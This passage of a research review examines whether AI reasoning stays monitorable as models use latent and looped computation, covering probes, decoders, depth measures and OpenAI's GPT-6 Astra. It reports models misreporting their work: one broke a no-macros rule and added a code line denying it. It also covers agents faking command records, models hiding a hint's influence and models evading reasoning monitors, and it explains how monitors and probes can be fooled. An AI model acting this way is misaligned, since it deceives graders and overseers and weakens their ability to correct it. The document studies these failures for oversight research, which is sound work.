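| None | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| Written | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.89 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.74 |
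| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.77 → 0.57 | 0.78 → 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to internal states mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent. In maths, hints often left a visible contradiction. When the model that reasoned in writing relied on a hint, its answer disagreed with its last calculation 79 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent otherwise. Common-sense questions have less clear-cut answers, so the model could write a plausible argument for whatever the user had suggested.

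The probe's high scores are weak evidence that anyone can read latent reasoning, because the probe did just as well on the model that didn't reason. It mostly used the model's state at the answer. When the researchers gave the monitors only the reasoning, text monitoring worked better for written maths and probes worked better for latent maths.

The latent models' scores also fell more on new questions. On common sense, they dropped by 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for the written model. That matters because real misbehaviour may not resemble the examples a monitor learned from. The experiment didn't include looped models, and copying a hint takes much less reasoning than planning to deceive someone.

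### Unwritten steps in large models

Decoders have also had some success with large models that reason in text but take unwritten steps within a forward pass. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Anthropic's experiment, the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the state with the ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

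They repeated this with 50 similar questions. The exchange produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This is stronger evidence than finding an expected word in a list, because the decoder's output correctly predicted what an edit would do.

However, the part of a state that the lens can decode into words accounts for at most a tenth of the state's variation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that models use this part for reporting and flexible reasoning, while more automatic processing happens elsewhere. It compares this to the difference between a person's deliberate plans and the brain circuits that adjust posture.

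In one test, the researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its state. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, a model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires tracking their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. So a model can use information that the lens doesn't show.

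Written descriptions can express more than a list of words. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used them to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Long before the model wrote any Russian, the descriptions kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

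In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to complete a task without macros, which are short routines that automate steps. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. Descriptions of its internal states referred to misleading whoever would grade the work, a motive the model hadn't written down.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the decoder's descriptions mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions. Nobody can check what the model suspected, but the rates changed as expected when the researchers made test questions more realistic or altered the relevant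 internal states. On a test involving blackmail, though, suspicion appeared more often in the written responses than in the decoder's descriptions.

The descriptions also contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the decoder named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. More training did not noticeably reduce the errors.

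Another limit is the amount of computation required. The decoder writes about 500 tokens for each state, so describing every state in a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, which would include many of those from the Hugging Face incident.

### Latent reasoning designed for auditors

Developers could instead build a model whose latent reasoning is meant to be decoded. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the Security-Auditability Dilemma with Auditable Latent Chain-of-Thought Alignment*, propose such a design because attackers can also read written reasoning. When a model reasoned in visible text about whether to refuse a request, attackers who adapted their prompts to that reasoning succeeded 76.3 percent of the time, compared with 25.9 percent when they couldn't see it. Even when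 the reasoning text is hidden, the model can cause harm by copying dangerous details from it into the answer.

Their design works as follows:

1. After each written step, a probe predicts whether the next one will be about safety.
2. If so, the model reasons in vectors, as Coconut does, instead of writing the step.
3. The model then returns to ordinary text.
4. If an authorised auditor supplies a secret trigger, the model turns the vectors back into written reasoning.

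Training pushes the last of these vectors to match the state another model reaches after processing the same step as text. The vectors should then guide the answer much as the text would have. Wang and colleagues report that their design reduced the success of adaptive attacks by more than 40 percent compared with strong alternatives.

For auditing, they aim to make the decoded text resemble the written step that the vectors replaced. A close match would show that the vectors preserve the intended reasoning, but they could still contain something else. The design also assumes that all the risk lies in the steps about safety. That may be reasonable for a model deciding whether to refuse a request, but not for one that hides a plan in apparently ordinary work. Because the model decodes its own vectors, the auditor has to rely on the system being audited.

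Built-in decoders may not make latent reasoning easier to monitor. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, SIM-CoT's decoder didn't improve monitoring on either task. On common-sense questions, it produced nearly the same uninformative phrase about "People" for every latent vector. The researchers suggest setting aside some latent vectors and training them specifically to support monitoring.

### Why decoders are hard to trust

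Researchers cannot directly check a decoder's translation of an internal state, because no person can read the state and nobody has an independent record of what it means. They instead test decoders on cases where they can predict what the state should contain, such as simple arithmetic, but those are also the cases where they least need a decoder.

A fluent description can be especially misleading. The model that writes it is good at predicting plausible text, so it could infer a likely thought and describe it even if the state doesn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most serious concern about their method's faithfulness. Probes and lenses perform simpler calculations, which leaves less room for invention.

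Models may also use concepts that have no words. The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that match a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. A list containing "user", "grader" and "deceive" doesn't show who is deceiving whom. Sentences can express such relationships, but a model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model.

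All these methods need access to internal states, so outside researchers and regulators would usually have to trust the developer's readings of a closed model.

Training can also make a decoder less reliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects cheating, the model may learn to cheat in a way the probe misses. Ferreira and colleagues cite research showing that disguising internal states can fool probes, and they leave open which probes could stay reliable under reinforcement learning.

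Training can change what a decoder shows even when it doesn't target the decoder. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the Jacobian lens even without an interruption. The model's dishonesty score also fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of whether it would admit to inventing a software bug, and rose back to 0.22 when the researchers removed the new components. The lens readings alone could not have shown that the words affected the model's behaviour.

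Defenders of latent reasoning can reply that written text has many of the same faults. It can leave out what influenced an answer, and nobody has an independent record of the model's motives. Penalising bad thoughts taught OpenAI's model to hide them, and developers can withhold the text from outsiders.

This reply is largely right, but decoding adds another source of error. When a model writes a step and reads it back, an overseer can read the same words. With latent reasoning, the overseer reads a decoder's output, which may misrepresent the step even if the latent state contains everything that matters. Decoders also work on models that reason in text, so better decoders would make both kinds of model easier to oversee.

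### What a decoder would have to demonstrate

Researchers first have to show that a decoder's output comes from the internal state and not from a good guess based on the prompt. They can test this by comparing the decoder with a model that reads only the prompt, and by running it on control models that lack the latent steps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their main tests. Researchers can therefore use those tests to tell whether a decoder is improving, but not whether it reveals anything the text doesn't.

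The decoder's output should also predict what happens when someone edits the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this while Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme about a carrot. The description of its state suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into states, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. An overseer would want a higher success rate and similar results for more important decisions.

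A useful decoder must work on wrong answers, new tasks and actual misbehaviour, as well as on familiar problems that the model solves correctly. It must also raise few enough false alarms that people can investigate them. Developers would need to retest the decoder after further training, since one that worked on one version of a model might fail on the next.

It is harder to establish how often a decoder misses something a model is hiding. One way to test this is to train a model to keep a secret and see whether auditors can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in how answers are scored during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes. AI auditors with access to the decoder could identify the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data.

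That success depended on the layer the decoder read. A decoder trained on states just before the model's midpoint revealed the cause, but one trained on states two-thirds of the way through revealed only some of the resulting habits. Earlier research had indicated which layer to use, but auditors looking for an unknown secret wouldn't have that help. A more demanding test would give auditors many models with different secrets, including some trained to evade decoders, and other models with no secret, and would not tell them which were which.

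## Does adding latent depth make written reasoning less informative?

Most looped models also write a chain of thought, so an overseer who has no reliable decoder can still read that text. But each extra loop lets a model do more work before it writes anything, and the text may then report less of the reasoning. Researchers have seen this in small looped models on some tasks but not others. GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly uses loops, writes less informative reasoning than the model before it. OpenAI also changed how it trained Astra, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from depth.

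### Measuring what a design can leave unwritten

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between readable points. It measures how much reasoning a design allows a model to do without writing it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the idea from complexity theory, where it is called circuit depth. They preferred it to counting layers because it isn't obvious what counts as a layer.

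They show how to count it in a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, where each step can combine at most two numbers:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result. That takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, all at once (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step). That takes 4 steps.
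- The output multiplies four numbers (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps). That takes 3 steps.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening both hidden layers from four units to eight adds only 2 steps, because each of the two sums needs one more round of pairing. Running the second hidden layer ten times instead of once adds 36 steps.

Looping therefore adds depth quickly. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, count a looped model's layers like this:

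effective layers = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

For Huginn, this gives 8 effective layers with one loop and 4 + 32 × 4 = 132 with 32 loops. The approximate formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives 81 steps per layer for vectors of 5,280 numbers and a context of 4,096 tokens, so Huginn's opaque serial depth is about 650 with one loop and 10,700 with 32. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate 11,662 for the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, an ordinary model with 27 billion parameters. With 32 loops, Huginn has almost the same opaque serial depth with only 3.5 billion.

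A model's calculated depth depends on which points in its computation count as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over repeated passes, carrying an intermediate state from each pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if people can't read those states, but only 1.1 times if they can.

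Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material and the developer hasn't since added vectors or invented tokens to what the model can pass on. Because this criterion depends on how the model is built and trained, a developer can calculate latent depth before training starts. However, text still counts as readable if later training turns it into gibberish, so a low latent depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

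### What a deeper model can leave out

Suppose a task takes 40 sequential steps, and a model can do 10 of them in one forward pass. The model has to write down at least three intermediate results, after steps 10, 20 and 30. If it can do 20 steps per pass, it needs to write down only one. It could then do a 20-step task without writing any intermediate results, and a monitor would see only the answer.

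This matters most for planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, on widely believed assumptions, shallow circuits can't solve one standard version of the problem of choosing a series of actions with uncertain results. A shallow model would therefore struggle to do much planning within one forward pass, and a deeper model might struggle less.

But three results, or one, are only the minimum the model has to write. A model that can do 20 steps silently might still write out all 40, because it learned from people who show their work or because writing helps it avoid mistakes.

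A model may also make little use of its extra depth. In most of the looped models that Olszowiec and colleagues tested, the first loop settled at least three-quarters of the tokens. Looping doesn't always add depth, either. Sheffield and colleagues note that a developer could replace a 120-layer model with 60 layers that run twice, which would leave the depth about the same.

Written reasoning can also become less informative when depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues mention a training method that teaches a model to do several steps it would otherwise write out within a single forward pass, which leaves a monitor less to read without adding layers. Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, used training alone to make the text more informative.

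### Adding loops to the same model

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether more loops make a model's text harder to monitor. They used the two versions of Ouro that write chains of thought, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Ouro usually loops through its layers four times, but researchers can change that number. The larger version has 48 layers, so it has 192 effective layers with four loops and 384 with eight. Because the weights stay the same, any change in the text must come from the extra loops.

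The models answered eight sets of questions. In five sets, the user's prompt included a correct guess at the answer. In the other three, the prompt added a condition the model should take into account. A separate AI monitor then read the chain of thought and judged whether it showed the model relying on this added information.

A model that would have answered correctly anyway has no influence to report. The score allows for this by estimating what share of the correct answers the hint was responsible for:

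influenced share = (accuracy with the hint − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the hint

score = share of correct answers that the monitor flags ÷ influenced share, up to a maximum of 1

If a model gets a question right 80 percent of the time with the hint and 40 percent without it, the influenced share is 0.5. A monitor that flags 30 percent of the correct answers then scores 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

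The score fell clearly on three of the eight sets, and only when the researchers had told the models to conceal the hint's influence. For the smaller model, one version of that test gave these results:

| Questions | Score with four loops | Score with eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Across 32 comparisons, changes in the score had no significant correlation with changes in accuracy or in the length of the reasoning, so the models weren't simply getting worse at the questions or writing less. Wang and colleagues read the responses and found that models with more loops tended either to treat the user's guess as a check on their own work or not to mention it.

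The extra loops may have made the models better at following an instruction about what to leave out. This ability, called CoT controllability, also increased in Astra. This explanation fits the results at least as well as the idea that the loops simply removed the need to write. If they had, the text should have become less informative even without an instruction to conceal anything.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Six or eight loops are more than Ouro used in training. Eight loops had badly hurt its accuracy on olympiad problems, although accuracy mostly held up on the questions that Wang and colleagues used. They also ran each question only four times in each condition, so a hint could sometimes look influential by chance.

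Wang and colleagues then compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. With no instruction to conceal anything, Nanbeige averaged 81 percent, while the ordinary models scored between 67 and 77 percent. When instructed to conceal, it matched or beat most of them. The comparison shows that a looped model's written reasoning can be as easy to monitor as that of its ordinary competitors, but it doesn't show that looping is harmless, because the models also differ in training data and abilities.

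However, two loops are only a modest test of added depth. Wang and colleagues also tried Huginn, which can run many more loops, but it rarely used the hints and didn't reliably follow instructions. They cite an experiment by Kuhn and two co-authors in which deeply recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones in one setting. The evidence from small models therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect at greater depth.

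### What happened with GPT-6 Astra

The argument about Astra began just before its release. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that had improved Astra's performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. On 3 September, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looping, in part of the model. Safety experts told the magazine that, as a result, people might sooner lose the ability to monitor the reasoning of AI agents.

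OpenAI released Astra the same day. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the dispute had helped write the 2025 statement on monitorability. One of them was OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Pachocki responded to the concerns by saying that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023 (quoted by Sheffield and colleagues). That rules out anything like Huginn's 32 loops, which multiply its effective layers by more than 16, as well as long chains of vectors like Coconut's.

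Pachocki's statement doesn't rule out an increase in depth large enough to matter. The models that came just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. If GPT-4 has a depth of 100, Astra could have a depth of up to 200, which would be twice the depth of an earlier model at 100 and about three times that of one at 67. Sheffield and colleagues consider a two- or threefold increase possible. Depth has grown so slowly in open models that even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth. The statement is also compatible with no increase, since a developer can loop fewer layers.

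OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the evaluations that Guan and colleagues developed. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol across most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote no reasoning, or almost none, more often than Sol did.

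When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap narrowed, especially for longer chains. It persisted in a test of destructive actions and in health questions that included a patient's opinion. There, the added information influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to justify them independently. The patient's sex had a similar unacknowledged influence in Bürger and colleagues' medical cases.

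Some of Astra's wording was also less direct. In coding tasks that models could only complete by cheating, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described its own as ordinary modular code. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but the indirect wording makes a short chain of thought harder to judge.

A monitor that saw only actions and final answers scored higher on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. But part of the improvement came from flaws in the tests, and a monitor that also saw the reasoning still generally did worse on Astra.

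OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also measured two abilities that could make the text less useful. CoT controllability is a model's ability to shape its reasoning on instruction, for example by writing only in lowercase letters. No-CoT capability is what the model can do with no written reasoning. UK AISI estimated it as a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to solve the maths problems that the model gets right half the time.

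| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, OpenAI's test (chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability, UK AISI's test | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on competition maths with no written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI compared chains of similar length because longer ones are harder for a model to control. The two controllability tests differ, so only the change within each row is informative.

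The time horizon rose by a factor of almost nine. UK AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate, because Astra might have memorized some answers if the problems or their solutions were in its training data. Other tests support the finding, though. Wang and colleagues cite Rohan Subramani, who found that Astra was good at questions that require combining several facts, and Neel Nanda, who found that it could solve complex reasoning tasks without written reasoning.

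UK AISI could usually understand the reasoning that Astra did write, but it was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases. Some early evidence also suggested that it became harder to read later in a long task.

When OpenAI instructed the models to misbehave without being detected, Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning more often than Sol did, but Astra apparently couldn't hide reasoning that a task required.

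### Why did Astra write less?

Astra's reasoning became less informative mainly because there was less of it. OpenAI attributes this to a reduced need and a reduced tendency to write. More depth would directly explain only the reduced need, but better training could explain both.

According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 statement and at the time an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that monitorability had fallen because the models were becoming more intelligent, not because of "architecture changes".

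In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture doesn't account for the changes in CoT controllability. The Stack reported this more broadly, as a claim about the whole fall in monitorability, but the card's sentence doesn't cover the rise in no-CoT capability, where extra depth should matter most.

OpenAI found that controllability rose along with no-CoT capability. One plausible reason is that a model that doesn't need its text to reach the answer can write whatever the user asks for. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described a quiet room with a desk and a mug, then answered correctly. If Astra's architecture improved its ability to answer without written reasoning, the architecture could have indirectly increased controllability.

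**Better pretraining.** Before a developer trains a model to reason, the model learns to predict ordinary text. Perplexity measures how well it does this:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If it gives each of them one in four, its perplexity is 4, and the lower number means better prediction.

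A model with lower perplexity would plausibly need to write less. People often state a result without the work behind it. To predict the next word after "The seventeenth prime number is", a model has to remember 59 or work it out within one forward pass. So training on prediction rewards unwritten computation, even in an ordinary transformer with no loops.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which OpenAI published on 10 November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity before later training were better at reasoning without writing (no-CoT capability). They used no-CoT capability and controllability as indirect measures of monitorability. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation between perplexity and no-CoT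 capability.

This supports Korbak's explanation, because a better base model would write less even if its depth stayed the same. But perplexity depends partly on architecture, and a developer may add loops because they help the model predict text. If looping lowered Astra's perplexity, and lower perplexity let Astra write less, then "greater intelligence" and "architecture" would both correctly describe the same change.

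Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that architecture played no part in the fall in monitorability, unless Astra's particular changes didn't improve no-CoT reasoning. draganover argues that architecture can add to the effect of perplexity. Sheffield and colleagues, also writing in November, said the cause of Astra's decline was unclear but thought the public evidence was consistent with depth contributing significantly.

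Researchers could separate the two by comparing looped and ordinary models that have the same perplexity. If the looped models could do more without writing out their reasoning, looping would add something beyond better prediction. Otherwise, looping would matter mainly because it improves prediction. Researchers would also need to check how much each model wrote, since a model that could answer without writing out its reasoning might still do so.

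Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability, or how much control a model has over its reasoning. The effect of reinforcement learning is more surprising, because an earlier OpenAI study, from March 2026, reported that models had little of this control and that further training after pretraining quickly reduced it. In Astra, controllability instead rose over the course of reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and it was still investigating the cause when it released the model.

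That reversal is a reason to doubt that capability alone explains what happened. Earlier models also became more capable during reinforcement learning but didn't gain control of their reasoning in the same way. Something about Astra's training or design must have differed, although greater capability could have made the difference possible.

The size of the change raises a similar doubt, because a ninefold rise in the no-CoT time horizon between Sol and Astra is a lot to attribute to gradual improvement. It would be less surprising if Astra's base model was much better than Sol's, or if contamination accounts for part of the rise. Extra depth could also have let Astra solve many problems that were just beyond what Sol could do in one forward pass. If many problems on a test need 20 steps, for example, a small increase in depth that takes a model from 19 steps to 20 can raise its score a lot.

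The experiments on Ouro and Nanbeige weigh somewhat against the idea that depth was the main cause. Doubling Ouro's loops changes its depth by about as much as Sheffield and colleagues consider possible for Astra, and it made the text less informative only under instructions to conceal. But OpenAI trained Astra with its architecture in place, while Ouro had never used the added loops before. Astra is also far more capable and might make better use of the same increase in depth.

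Several causes most likely acted together. Better pretraining probably let Astra do more reasoning without writing it down, and extra depth, if Astra has it, would have added to that. Something in its later training then made it better at controlling what it wrote. How much each contributed matters because a developer can remove loops from the next model far more easily than it can give up better pretraining.

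### The trend beyond Astra

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute had been tracking these properties in pre-release tests of leading models. The technical report behind that summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. In May, the institute had predicted that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless developers and governments intervened.

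Pachocki and colleagues also expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If so, avoiding loops would slow this change but not stop it. An ordinary transformer of fixed depth still has to write out intermediate steps when a task needs more sequential steps than it can fit into one forward pass. Better training can increase the number that fit, up to the limit set by the model's depth. Developers can raise that limit in a looped model by adding loops.

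## Is readable but unreliable text safer than binding but opaque reasoning?

For now, readable text is safer. A monitor that reads it will miss whatever the model leaves out, but will still catch some bad reasoning. A monitor can't catch bad reasoning in a latent state it can't read, even if the answer depends completely on that state. This could reverse if decoders for latent states improve, or if models learn to leave bad reasoning out of their text.

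People have argued about this mostly in online essays and posts, many of them written in the days around Astra's release. Both sides rely on weak steps, which are easier to see when the premises are written out.

### Can misleading text be worse than none?

One argument against relying on written reasoning is that it gives false assurance:

1. A model's text can leave out the consideration that decided its answer.
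2. People who read clean text become more confident that the model is safe.
3. Confident people skip other checks, or give the model more access.
4. They may therefore end up less safe than if they had nothing to read.

Experiments with hints and medical cases support the claim that models leave things out of their written reasoning. There is also some evidence of misplaced confidence. METR worried that the AI models it used to read the Hugging Face transcripts had made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

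But the conclusion doesn't follow for a reader who knows how often the text leaves things out. That reader can give clean text little weight, or ignore it, and be no worse off for having it. The harm comes when developers choose to skip other checks. Incriminating text is also useful even when clean text has little value, because a model that hides its plan in nine runs and writes it down in the tenth has still revealed it.

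Decoders can give false assurance too. *Reflections on Neuralese* discusses translators that learn what a vector means by guessing the situation that produced it. Suppose a user asks two models for secure code. One model's state means "I'm going to write this faithfully", and the other's means "I'm going to deceive the user while writing this". Because the same request produced both states, a translator of this kind would translate both as "Please write me secure code", even when working as intended.

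### Would latent thoughts be more honest?

Training a model to give agreeable answers can also distort its written reasoning, but some defenders of latent reasoning expect the effect on vectors to be smaller. Written reasoning closely resembles an answer, so habits carry over easily from one to the other, while a vector that stands for a whole thought has no such resemblance. If they are right, decoding the vectors might reveal less distorted reasoning than monitoring the text.

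This is a reasonable guess, but its defenders offer no experiment to support it. A different defence of latent reasoning, the 2026 post *Neuralese is actually probably good for alignment*, gives a reason to doubt it. When a model writes a token, it picks at random from the likely ones, and training can't trace the effect of a small change through that pick. Developers therefore have to score whole attempts. Latent vectors involve no such pick, so training can work backwards from the answer and adjust every step.

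The post's author considers this a safety advantage. Say a developer wants a model to think before it tells a joke. There is no simple test for whether a joke is funny, so developers usually train a second model to score the jokes, and the first model may learn to fool the scorer. With latent reasoning, the developer could collect good jokes and train all the hidden steps to make those jokes more likely, without using a scorer that the model could fool.

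However, if training on answers directly adjusts every latent step, it is hard to train the answers without also changing the latent thoughts. For example, training a model to give polite answers would also change the thoughts behind them.

Replies to the post raise other problems. A developer can pursue the same goal with written reasoning, by rewarding chains that make the good joke more likely. Latent training is then safer only if it tends to find more benign ways to reach that goal, which the post doesn't show. Its author answers that rewards of this kind are probably too sparse to work well. Many tasks also have countless good answers, so a model that thinks of one good joke gets little credit if the training example is a different joke. The author also expects that agents, which use tools to pursue goals, will still need reinforcement learning and, for tasks like joke-writing, a scorer.

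Written reasoning has some protection as long as developers reward only outcomes, not the reasoning itself. But Pachocki explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that this protection is weakening because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. This supports the complaint that written reasoning is unreliable, but a latent reasoner would have to send the same messages, using the same weights it reasons with.

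### If readable text is fading, why protect it?

After the reports about Astra, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that readable reasoning had always been too fragile to be a backstop for long-term safety. He wanted efforts to make models understandable to go far beyond it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break a tool just because it will eventually fail, while it is still useful and has no replacement.

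*What is neuralese?* makes the same point with an analogy to deciding whether to trust someone with a high-stakes job. You can interview them, or hire a research team that may one day learn to read intentions from brain scans. Interviews are imperfect, but nobody would give them up for scans that don't work yet. Even if the scans worked, you would probably want both.

It is uncertain whether latent reasoning will replace text. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, written in 2025 at the research group Aether, gives arguments on both sides. Vectors carry far more information than words, and developers spend a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning and other later training, where latent designs are at less of a disadvantage. On the other hand, nearly all available training data is text, and carrying vectors from one token to the next prevents a model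 from processing a whole passage at once during initial training, which makes that training much less efficient. The post reaches no confident conclusion, but it predicts that if latent models turn out to be much more capable, developers won't accept the "safety tax" of keeping text for long.

That prediction is about what developers will do under competition, and it doesn't make latent reasoning any safer. If text reasoning is likely to fall out of use, developers have a strong reason to work on decoders now. They can build and test decoders on models that reason in text, without adopting latent reasoning.

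Keeping text also gives researchers more time for that work. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than 20 ways oversight could weaken. The paper calls methods that examine internal states a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

### Who can read it, and when?

Anyone with access to a model's written reasoning can read it, and so can a cheaper model that the developer trusts more. *13 Arguments* points out that this readability has commercial value, since developers and customers use the reasoning to find out why a model ignored an instruction. Taylor and colleagues also count written reasoning among the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers to act. A manager who reads "Let's hack" can see the problem, but one who is shown a probe score of 0.93 has to ask what the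 probe measures and how often it is wrong.

People can also understand the words without a decoder, as long as the model keeps using them in their ordinary senses. Astra's compressed phrases suggest that a model may stop doing so.

Readable reasoning may also make scheming harder. *13 Arguments* compares it to playing a game of social deception against opponents who can read your inner monologue. You would probably lose much more often. You might still win with a trick simple enough to carry out without thinking about it in words, but not with an elaborate one.

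Reasoning text is especially useful after an incident, when other records may be false. Some of the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in learned to fake the record of their own actions, so that an agent could appear to run one command while the system ran another. METR found such fakes in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their reasoning text. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

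Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist on the investigating team, thinks latent reasoning would have made this much more dangerous. In comments quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), he warns that agents able to plan at length in latent states could have used faked commands to build an elaborate false story, with no sign of it in their text. Alex Mallen, another AI safety researcher, doubts that the investigators could have uncovered half of what they found without the chain of thought.

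### How easily could developers turn back?

Mallen also worries that a move to opaque reasoning could be hard to reverse. Agents that reason privately for long periods may develop concepts that people don't have, and groups of agents may start to communicate in vectors because it is more efficient. By then, he argues, returning to models that think in ordinary language would be hugely expensive for a company.

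Astra is a long way from that, and some people thought the alarm was excessive. An AI researcher who goes by xuan pointed out that looped models had been around for years and still write a chain of thought. Xuan considers a few loops much like a few more layers, deserving about as much concern, but would reconsider if Astra ran the equivalent of about 100 forward passes before each token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, also tried to calm the debate by describing looping as simply reusing layers.

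Greenblatt is mainly concerned about what comes next. He notes that Pachocki's statement about Astra's limited depth would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI could easily turn up. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* accepts much of both views. It finds no reason to fear a looped model more than an ordinary one of the same depth. But adding layers to an ordinary model makes training slower and more expensive, while a developer might train a looped model with few loops and then run it with many.

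It is unclear how often that would work. Huginn can use 64 loops although it rarely did in training, while Ouro gets worse beyond the four it trained with. Larger looped models also tend to use fewer loops, and Loopie, the largest open one in the post's survey, uses two. So xuan is probably right that Astra's loops are a modest change on their own, and Greenblatt is right that they could make a larger change easier. *Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos* adds that once developers accept some latent recurrence, they have no natural place to stop.

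Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is more optimistic that developers could reverse a move to latent reasoning. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, he suggests judging models by whether they can carry out sabotage without a monitor catching them. If a new design makes monitoring worse, the developer can remove it from the next training run. He thinks clear evidence of harm would make it easier to win support for this than for a ban in advance.

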